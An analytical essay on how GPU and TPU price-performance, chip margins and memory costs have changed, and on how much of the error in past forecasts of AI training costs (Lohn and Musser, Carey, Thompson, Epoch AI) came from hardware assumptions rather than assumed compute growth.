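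None of these series measures rental prices, which Lohn and Musser used. Rental prices can stay flat for years and then change suddenly. AI Impacts noted that the hourly price of one large Amazon server, paid three years in advance, fell from $1.17 in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. That server had no GPUs, and Amazon's GPU rental prices stayed flat after 2017. Rental prices may therefore lag well behind gains in hardware price-performance.

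The series also leave out electricity, so they probably understate slightly how fast computing became cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per watt grew 55 percent a year for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year. Speed per dollar grew more slowly, so the electricity needed for each operation has fallen faster than its hardware cost.

Memory is a more serious omission. Per dollar, the speed at which a GPU can read its memory grew only 7.8 percent a year, and the amount of memory grew 9 percent. At those rates, a dollar buys twice the memory speed after about nine years and twice the capacity after about eight. Tasks that depend on memory speed, which often include answering a single user's request, have benefited little from the improvement that the other figures show, though training is affected less.

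### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, was the company's first data-center GPU with circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the P100's performance at about 5.5 times its launch price, adjusted for inflation. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, allowing for rounding.

These figures count bit-operations. The P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has four, so the number of operations grew four times as much as the number of bit-operations, by a factor of about 800 in total and 150 per dollar. A developer who uses 8-bit numbers on the GB300 gets about 50 times as many operations per dollar as on the P100. The GB300's lower 8-bit score reduces the per-dollar gain in bit-operations from a factor of 37 to about 25, but each operation uses half as many bits as on the P100, so the gain in operations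 is twice that.

Over nine years, a factor of 37 means a doubling every 1.7 years, and a factor of 25 means a doubling every 1.9 years. But the gain was uneven. The following figures compare bit-operations per dollar with those of an H100 at its 2025 price. The P100's figure follows from the factor of 37, and the others are from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Introduced | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
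| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.63 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.80 in early 2023, 1.00 by late 2025 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.3 (about 1.55 at 8 bits) |

Performance per dollar rose tenfold in the first four years, doubling every 1.2 years, mostly because of matrix units. From the A100 to the GB200, it rose 2.7-fold in four years, doubling every 2.8 years. The true pace was a little faster, because the table treats the A100's price as if it were in 2023 dollars rather than 2020 dollars. Even so, progress at constant precision clearly slowed after 2020.

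### What Nvidia charges and what Google pays

A buyer pays the seller's profit as well as the cost of making the chip. If the seller's gross margin is m, meaning the share of the price that is left after production costs, then

price = production cost ÷ (1 − m)

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates Nvidia's margin on the chip at about 80 percent. That implies a price of $6,400 ÷ 0.2 = $32,000, which is within the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Huang gave for a Blackwell GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang then added that prices would vary. The estimate covers only the GPU module, not the rest of the server.

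| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share of a $32,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 9% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Processor dies | under $960 | under 3% |
| Everything else, including defects in packaging | at least $1,440 | at least 5% |
| Nvidia's gross profit | about $25,600 | 80% |

As with the H100, the processor dies account for very little of the price. If Nvidia accepted a 50 percent margin, the price would fall to $12,800 and a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computation, without any change to the chip. At one doubling every two years, the same gain would take more than two and a half years.

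Changes in margin can therefore add to or hide the effect of technical progress on performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85 percent. At an 85 percent margin, a B200 would sell for about $42,700 instead of $32,000, so a thinner margin may have raised performance per dollar by a third. The estimates for the two chips come from different analysts, and an error of a few percentage points in either would change this result considerably.

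Nvidia can charge so much partly because its customers find it hard to switch to another supplier. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's on 16-bit arithmetic. They did not expect this to shift the market much, because Nvidia's software is more efficient and more widely supported.

Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own TPUs and buying them through Broadcom, a chip company that helps develop them and arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI prices a TPU at production cost plus Broadcom's margin, which it puts at 50 to 65 percent. On this basis, TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and 3.3 times that of a GB200. Trainium2, which Amazon designed for itself, delivers 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar.

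Most of the TPU's advantage over Nvidia's chips comes from lower margins. Dividing each figure by the share of the chip's price that covers production gives a rough comparison at cost. The GB200 scores 1.76 ÷ 0.2, or about 9, if its margin matches the B200's. The TPU scores between 5.9 ÷ 0.5 and 5.9 ÷ 0.35, or about 12 to 17. At cost, its advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to somewhere between 1.3 and 1.9.

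Google's claim for its newer Ironwood TPU implies a smaller advantage than the v6e figures do. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Google says that owning and running the chip costs it about 44 percent less than a GB200 server, presumably per GPU. Ironwood does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with about 5,000 trillion for Blackwell, so Google would get about 1.6 times as many operations per dollar (0.92 ÷ 0.56). The cost of ownership includes electricity and buildings, which are about as expensive whoever designs the chip, so a smaller gap is expected.

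Outside customers pay more than Google does for computation on TPUs, because rental prices include Google's margin, which Epoch AI does not count. Google's first direct sales of TPUs to other companies came too late to be included in the data. But the forecasts were about what any company could afford, and Google, one of the companies that train the largest models, got its computation for considerably less than Nvidia's prices would suggest.

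### Dearer memory and wafers in 2026

Epoch AI's sales series ends just before memory and wafer prices rose in 2026. The B200's cost breakdown gives an idea of how much those increases matter.

If the price of memory doubled, making a B200 would cost $9,300 instead of $6,400, an increase of 45 percent. If Nvidia added only the extra $2,900 to the price, the buyer would pay 9 percent more. If it kept its margin at 80 percent, the price would also rise by 45 percent, to $46,500, which would cancel about a year of progress at the rates above. Wafer prices matter much less, since a 10 percent increase adds less than $100 to the cost of a B200.

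Companies that design their own chips have less protection from higher memory prices. Production costs make up 35 to 50 percent of what Google pays for a TPU, so more expensive memory raises Google's costs by a larger percentage than those of a customer whose supplier absorbs the increase. A lasting memory shortage would therefore narrow Google's advantage, unless Nvidia raised its prices to match.

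### The argument that GPUs no longer improve

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for work on low-precision arithmetic, revived the claim that hardware progress is over. In the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers writes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that designers have since added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, a circuit that moves data while the chip calculates, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers considers these options exhausted and says the last generation of significant improvements has essentially already arrived.

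Dettmers argues that moving data limits how much arithmetic a chip can do. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory, and a larger memory is on average farther away. Designers could easily add far more arithmetic circuits, but memory could not supply them with numbers. Using fewer bits per number helped with both speed and memory, but below 4 bits, improving one would worsen the other.

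Dettmers holds that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, and that better GPUs used to supply much of this growth without a matching rise in cost. If GPUs stop improving, AI developers would have to pay for all of the growth and would face the cost wall again. Dettmers expected scaling to continue for one or two more years and improvements to whole racks of GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027.

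Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and running trained models often uses less than 10 percent. Developers could therefore do much more with existing chips by using better software and 4-bit training. Fu also argues that current models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and had barely begun to use large clusters of the newest chips.

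The two continued the argument in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast. Fu added that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the small programs that determine how much of a chip's speed a model uses.

Dettmers's chronology does not fit Nvidia's data-center chips well. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit circuits and high-bandwidth memory arrived in 2016 and matrix units in 2017. Only the data-moving circuit and the two shorter formats came after 2018. Epoch AI's measure doesn't count shorter formats as such, and it leaves out the data-moving circuit because it uses peak speeds. Yet by that measure, performance per dollar rose 2.7-fold from the A100 to the GB200. Dettmers's list omits two gains: the GB200's GPU has almost four times as many transistors as the A100, and each transistor does about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic.

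The claim looks stronger if ordinary graphics cards are included. The best-value GPU that AI Impacts found in 2017 cost three cents for every billion 32-bit operations a second, and no card had beaten it by early 2020. A $20 reward for finding a better one went unclaimed. In 2025 dollars, that card delivered about 0.8 trillion bit-operations a second per dollar, more than an H100 and over half as much as the average accelerator that companies bought at the end of 2025. By this measure, the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys has hardly improved since 2017.

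But most of the arithmetic in training does not require 32-bit precision. A GB200 does about five times as many 8-bit operations per dollar as that card did 32-bit operations. It also has the memory and fast links that large models require, which a cheap graphics card lacks. The comparison shows how much of an accelerator's price pays for things other than arithmetic, not that training stopped getting cheaper.

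Dettmers's argument about memory is better supported. Memory speed per dollar of GPU rose 7.8 percent a year, while 16-bit arithmetic speed per dollar rose 41 percent, and memory is now the most expensive part of a B200. Using numbers with fewer bits has made up for much of this difference. If developers cannot go below 4 bits, they can't take this method any further, and peak speed per dollar will become a less and less reliable measure of what a real training run costs.

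Fu's utilization figure of 20 percent supports both sides. Raising it to the 30 to 50 percent that Lohn and Musser regarded as a practical limit would cut the cost of computation by 33 to 60 percent, as much as one to three years of hardware progress. But a developer can make this gain only once, the same objection Dettmers raises to other improvements. Low utilization also means that buyers have not received all the performance they paid for. If a chip offers twice the peak speed per dollar but developers use half as large a share of it, an operation costs as much as before. This has probably not happened in general, since utilization seems to have risen slightly over the years.

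The lag that Fu describes is visible in the sales data. Blackwell chips first accounted for more than half of quarterly spending in the second quarter of 2025, and buyers then had to install them, so hardly any model available when Dettmers wrote could have benefited much from them.

Nvidia's Rubin has since directly tested the prediction that no significant generation would follow. It trains 3.5 times as fast as the first Blackwell chips with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, though its 16-bit speed rose only in line with its transistor count. For 8-bit training, a Rubin GPU is better value than a GB200 if it costs less than 3.5 times as much. On Epoch AI's measure, it is better value than a GB300 if it costs less than 2.3 times as much. Whether price-performance keeps doubling every two years now depends as much on Rubin's price as on its performance.

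## How much of the error came from hardware and how much from other assumptions

Price-performance doubled about every two years, faster than most of the forecasters had assumed. Rerunning each forecast with the measured rate, and then with the compute that developers actually used, would show how much of their error the faster doubling explains.

### The training runs from 2020 to 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Training it took nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times feature. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces the feature's figures to Epoch AI, so they are estimates from outside OpenAI.

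In the table below, the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra come from Bhatia. The figure for Grok 3 comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, and the one for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which listed it as the largest known run before Astra. The costs are rough calculations that hold Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day constant until the start of 2022 and then halve it every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025.

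| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | PetaFLOPS-days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3,640 | $1.65 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 30,000 | $11 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 240,000 | $67 million |
| Grok 3 | early 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 million | $440 million |
| Grok 4 | mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 million | $620 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | 11.6 million | $780 million |

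These costs agree fairly well with Epoch AI's own estimates, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. In that chart, the most expensive run by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. In the table, Grok 4 costs about nine times as much as GPT-4.

Astra's cost can also be estimated from its hardware. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full price of such a system, including buildings and network, at about $55,000 per GPU, or $5.5 billion for 100,000. At 40 percent utilization, the GPUs would do about 10²⁰ operations a second and finish the run in 116 days. If OpenAI uses the system for 3.9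 years, the run takes up 8 percent of that time, so Astra's share of the price is about $450 million before electricity. This is less than the $780 million rental estimate, as expected, because a rental price includes the cloud company's profit.

Training compute grew about 3,200-fold in the six and a quarter years from GPT-3 to Astra, which is 3.6-fold a year, or a doubling every six and a half months. Epoch AI, using many leading language models rather than two, gives a rate of fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's growth slowed to about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Astra. It was also uneven, because Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

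Epoch AI also finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year while cost grows 3.5-fold, operations per dollar must grow 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43-fold a year. They therefore double about every 1.9 years, close to the rates measured directly from chip prices.

A single training run accounts for only a small part of what these companies spend. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue has also grown quickly. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic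 rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But in June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which build the data centers, was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year.

### Lohn and Musser's date with measured prices

Lohn and Musser's trendline stood at just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or $450 million, at the start of 2022. With the price of compute held constant, it reached US GDP about 4.45 years later, in June 2026. Doubling every 3.4 months, or 3.53 times a year, the cost would double 15.7 times over that period, which implies a GDP limit of about $24 trillion.

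If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, h in the formula for the time to a cost wall is 1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.59, and

T = 15.7 ÷ (3.53 − 0.59) = 5.3 years

This moves the date to about May 2027, eleven months later than with constant prices. Lohn and Musser's delays were slightly longer than the formula gives, probably because they let prices start falling before 2022, and on that basis the delay would be about thirteen months. Either way, knowing the true rate of hardware progress in advance would have changed their date by about a year.

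Correcting the compute trend has a much larger effect. On the line from GPT-3 to Astra, compute doubles 1.86 times a year and reaches about 28,000 petaFLOPS-days at the start of 2022, close to GPT-3.5's total. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day, that much compute would cost $12.5 million. The cost has to double 20.9 times to reach $24 trillion, which takes 20.9 ÷ 1.86 = 11.2 years if prices stay constant.

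| Compute | Constant prices | Price-performance doubles every 4 years | Every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser's trend | June 2026 | late 2026 | May 2027 |
| Actual growth | early 2033 | start of 2035 | mid-2038 |

The dates in the second row are what the original method gives with better numbers. They are not predictions, since nobody will spend a year of US GDP on one model.

### The gap in September 2026

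Comparing costs at a single date gives a clearer division of the error. By the time OpenAI released Astra, 56 months after the start of 2022, Lohn and Musser's trendline had doubled another 16.5 times. It called for a model of 9 × 10¹⁰ petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost $41 trillion at constant prices. Astra took 1.16 × 10⁷ petaFLOPS-days and cost something like $780 million. The predicted cost is therefore about 53,000 times the actual one, a gap of 4.7 orders of magnitude. It has two parts:

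- The trendline had 7,800 times Astra's compute, which is 3.9 orders of magnitude.
- The price of a petaFLOPS-day fell from $450 to about $67, a factor of 6.7, which is 0.8 orders of magnitude.

Hardware accounts for 18 percent of the error when Lohn and Musser assume constant prices. They also tried falling prices, and the hardware error is smaller in those cases.

| Price-performance in the forecast | Total gap (orders of magnitude) | From compute | From price | Share from price |
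|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 18% |
| Doubles every 4 years | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3% |

The share of the error that came from price depends somewhat on the estimate of Astra's cost. If price-performance doubled every two years instead of every 1.7, the share falls from 18 percent to 15. With the $450 million estimate for a company that owns its chips, it rises to about 22 percent, though part of that comes from the difference between owning and renting rather than from better chips.

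Much of the compute error already existed when Lohn and Musser published. At the start of 2022, their trendline was about 36 times as high as the line through the actual models, an error of 1.6 orders of magnitude. The other 2.3 orders of magnitude arose afterward, because compute doubled every 6.5 months instead of the projected 3.4.

Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to train the $41 trillion model. They were right that the trend would soon break, since GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about a hundredth of the compute that the trendline projected for that date. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later noted that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly in the 2020s than in most of the 2010s.

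The reason they gave is harder to defend. Cost was the first of their three limits, but the trend broke when the largest runs still cost a few million dollars, thousands of times less than the search for the Higgs boson. Developers could have paid for much larger models in 2019 and 2020, but apparently they either did not yet see enough reason to or did not know how to train them. The limit on cost was therefore a good reason to think the trend had to end by a certain date, but it does not explain well why the trend ended when it did.

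They also wrote that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Compute has since grown about 400-fold from its early 2022 level. This is still a large increase, though the old trend would have multiplied compute by 90,000.

### A separate estimate for GPT-4

Lohn and Musser's more modest projection, for a model they called GPT-4 that was a hundred times the size of GPT-3, was much more accurate. They projected that training would take 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than twice the 240,000 that the real GPT-4 took, and cost $200 million, about three times the $67 million in the table.

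They also calculated that the work would occupy 7,600 GPUs for a year. The roughly 24,000 A100s that OpenAI used would take about 80 days at 40 percent utilization, equivalent to 5,300 GPUs for a year.

Part of this success was luck. Lohn and Musser used an early formula from OpenAI that called for relatively little training data. By the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 17.5 trillion parameters would need 350 trillion tokens and

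6 × 1.75 × 10¹³ × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10²⁸ operations

That is nearly a thousand times their estimate and far more than any known model has used. Their compute estimate was close, but the model they assumed would have been much too large for that amount of compute. Still, using the same price of $450, the same two people forecast the cost of the next leading model within a factor of about three once they stopped extrapolating the 3.4-month trend.

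### Carey's spending limits

Carey's hardware assumption has held up well. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the price of an operation falls tenfold every 5.6 years, which is toward the fast end of Carey's range of 4 to 12 years. The assumption about compute growth was much further off. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017, and Astra used about 6,200 times as much nearly nine years later. Compute therefore grew by 0.43 orders of magnitude a year instead of the 1.03 Carey assumed.

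With these values, Carey's formula for the time in which cost rises tenfold gives

1 ÷ (0.43 − 1/5.6) = 4.0 years

The corrected version of Carey's calculation gave 1.05 to 1.28 years. A $20 billion run costs 3.3 orders of magnitude more than Carey's starting point of $10 million, so it would now come after about 13 years, in late 2031, instead of in 2022. A $200 billion run would come in late 2035. The dates below for the $200 billion run show how much the result depends on hardware under each compute trend.

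| Price of an operation falls tenfold every | With Carey's compute trend | With actual compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | start of 2023 | 2031 |
| 5.6 years (measured) | mid-2023 | late 2035 |
| 4 years | start of 2024 | late 2042 |

Carey's slow and fast cases were only a year apart, but with actual growth they are almost twelve years apart.

According to one of Carey's footnotes, the trend would reach 13 million petaFLOPS-days when a run cost $20 billion. OpenAI used nearly as much computation, 11.6 million petaFLOPS-days, to train Astra, about four and a half years later than the trend implied and for less than a twentieth of the cost. The extra years alone would make computation about six times cheaper. Most of the remaining difference comes from Carey's rough starting figure for AlphaGo Zero. Astra also passed Carey's brain-simulation milestone of 7 million petaFLOPS-days.

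Carey's limits are hard to test because no known training run has come near them. Astra's cost is about 4 percent of his $20 billion limit for a company and 0.4 percent of his limit for the US government. Yet $20 billion no longer looks like a lot for a large AI company to spend. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend twice that on computing in a year, though that covers much more than one training run. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion to build, so investors were prepared to pay more than Carey's company limit for hardware that can train several models.

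Willingness to pay has therefore grown, but a higher limit delays the wall only modestly. Raising the limit tenfold delays it by 3.3 ÷ 2.94 = 1.1 years with Lohn and Musser's compute trend and measured prices, or by 2.6 years with actual compute growth. The more important error was to assume that developers would keep increasing their spending as fast as the trend required until they reached the limit. Instead, they spent only a fraction of their budgets on any single run and used the rest for experiments and for answering users' requests. Companies are still raising their spending limits. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, refers to a compute bill of $750 billion in the draft documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, presumably spread over many years.

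### Five orders of magnitude on ImageNet

Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5 percent error on ImageNet would take 100,000 times as much computation as the best model of 2020 and cost about $100 billion. Since mid-2020, computation per dollar has grown about ninefold if it doubled every two years, or fourteenfold if every 1.7 years. Buyers of Nvidia's chips may have gained less, since a GB300 does about five times as many 8-bit operations per dollar as an A100 does 16-bit operations. Better hardware has therefore covered between 0.7 and 1.1 of the five orders of magnitude required, and the same run would now cost $7 billion to $20 billion.

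Better algorithms probably contributed more than hardware. Thompson and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold every three years, which would be a factor of about 140 since mid-2020. Lohn and Musser cite a slower rate: in 2018, matching AlexNet took a twenty-fifth of the computation it had taken in 2012. At that rate, the gain since mid-2020 would be a factor of about 30. Combined with a ninefold hardware gain, these rates reduce the $100 billion to about $80 million and $350 million, respectively, both less than the estimated cost of Grok 4. However, both rates come from before 2020 and may not hold for the most accurate models. Thompson and colleagues also pointed out that finding better algorithms may take more computing power.

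The cost also depends on the curve that relates computation to error. Reducing the error from 11.5 to 5 percent cuts it by a factor of 2.3. If computation grows with the ninth power of performance, as Thompson and colleagues found when they measured the computation for a single pass through the network, this reduction takes 2.3⁹, or about 1,800, times as much computation. The statistical uncertainty in that result allows exponents from 7 to 13.9, which correspond to factors of 340 and 107,000. When they instead measured the total capability of the hardware used in training, the exponent was about 14, which gives the 100,000-fold increase. In theory, the exponent could be as low as 4, which gives a factor of 28. Choosing an exponent of 14 instead of 9 adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to the estimated computation, more than hardware has improved since.

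Nobody appears to have reached a 5 percent error rate. One of the best published results, from Google's CoCa model in 2022, was about 9 percent. The forecast holds in that narrow sense. But if reaching the target would now cost less than a leading language model, computing costs cannot be the main reason nobody has done it. Developers have put their money into general language models, and an error rate for labeling photographs is a poor measure of how those have improved. Thompson and colleagues treated five tests as representative of deep learning, but the most valuable progress came on tasks that none of the five measured.

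### A projection that was too low

Epoch AI's 2022 projection is the only one of the four that was too low. Its median path for the largest training run of 2025 was 10²⁵·⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁵·³ to 10²⁶·¹. Grok 4 used about 10²⁶·⁷, six times the median and more than three times the top of the range.

Hardware had little to do with this. Epoch AI gave a weight of 75 percent to the scenario in which the price of an operation falls tenfold every 12 years, which was too pessimistic by about a factor of two. But hardware enters the simulation only through the date when fast growth gives way to slow growth. Each simulated path starts to mix in the slower rate from 2022, and the weight w of the fast rate in a given year is

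w = e^(−(year − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (reversion date − 2022)²))

If the reversion date is 2030, as in the pessimistic scenario, w is still 0.93 in 2025, and the slow rate reduces compute in that year by about 0.14 orders of magnitude. If the date is 2040, as in the optimistic scenario, the reduction is 0.03. Replacing the most pessimistic hardware scenario with the most optimistic one would have raised the projection by only about 0.1 orders of magnitude, out of a total error of 0.8.

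Faster growth in compute explains more of the error. Epoch AI assumed that compute would double every six months, or grow fourfold a year, but the compute used for the leading language models grew fivefold a year. Over three years, that difference adds up to 0.3 orders of magnitude. The remaining 0.4 probably comes from the starting level, because Epoch AI fitted its trend to more than a hundred notable models, and the largest models lie above that trend.

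The projection for 2030, 10²⁸·⁷ operations, now looks more realistic. Developers would reach it if compute grew from Astra's level by about threefold a year, OpenAI's average rate since GPT-4.

### Why the order of the corrections matters

The share of the error that comes from hardware depends on how one measures the error. Lohn and Musser's cost error can be split in only one way if one measures it in orders of magnitude, because cost is compute multiplied by price and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Correcting the price removes 0.8 orders of magnitude whether one corrects it before or after the compute.

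In dollars, hardware's share of the error depends on whether one corrects the price or the compute first. If one corrects the price first, the predicted $41 trillion falls to $6 trillion, so hardware seems to explain 85 percent of the error. If one corrects the compute first, the prediction falls to $5.2 billion, and correcting the price then removes only another $4.4 billion, about a hundredth of one percent of the original error. Both percentages are correct, but neither is a useful measure of how much of the error came from hardware.

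Dates have the same problem, but it is milder. Correcting both assumptions delays the point at which Lohn and Musser forecast that training would become unaffordable by twelve years, from June 2026 to mid-2038.

| Order of correction | Years from hardware | Years from compute | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 0.9 | 11.1 | 7% |
| Compute first | 5.2 | 6.8 | 43% |
| Average of the two | 3.1 | 8.9 | 25% |

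Subtracting 0.59 reduces the formula's denominator by a sixth when g is 3.53, but by almost a third when g is 1.86. The effect of correcting hardware therefore depends on whether compute is also corrected, and about four of the twelve years appear only when both corrections are made. Averaging over the two orders in which the corrections can be made splits those four years equally between hardware and compute, but this equal split is only a convention.

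Better hardware also caused part of the growth in compute, because cheaper computation helped developers train larger models. None of these calculations includes that effect. If prices had stayed at their early 2022 level, the $780 million that OpenAI spent on Astra would have bought 1.7 million petaFLOPS-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about seven times GPT-4's total but only half of Grok 3's. In orders of magnitude, falling prices account for about 24 percent of the growth in compute from GPT-3 to Astra, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The true effect of falling prices could be larger or smaller, because with computation nearly seven times as expensive, companies might have earned less and invested less, or they might have spent more to stay ahead of their competitors.

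### When budgets stop growing

Hardware would matter most if companies stopped increasing their budgets, since compute could then grow only as fast as computation gets cheaper. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates when this might happen. From 2022 to 2026 the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost recently grew 2.35-fold a year. If cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay describes the first figure as barely plausible and the second as out of reach unless AI has become far more capable by then.

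Once spending levels off, growth in compute would drop to the rate of hardware progress, about 1.4-fold a year. The essay expects training systems to become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that gain through cheaper hardware alone would take about 22 years. The estimate is now very sensitive to the hardware rate:

| Price-performance | Years to another 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
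| Doubles every 1.7 years | 19 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 22 |
| Rises tenfold every 12 years | 40 |

A commenter under the essay thinks growth would not fall so far, because even if investors stopped increasing their spending, chip factories could still expand and sellers would have to accept lower margins. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year and the same gain would take 17 years. The essay's author replies that removing the sellers' profits could reduce the cost of a system by at most about 60 percent, a one-time saving of 2.8 years. The commenter's higher rate therefore requires factories to keep expanding by 30 percent a year for well over a decade while their customers' budgets stay flat.
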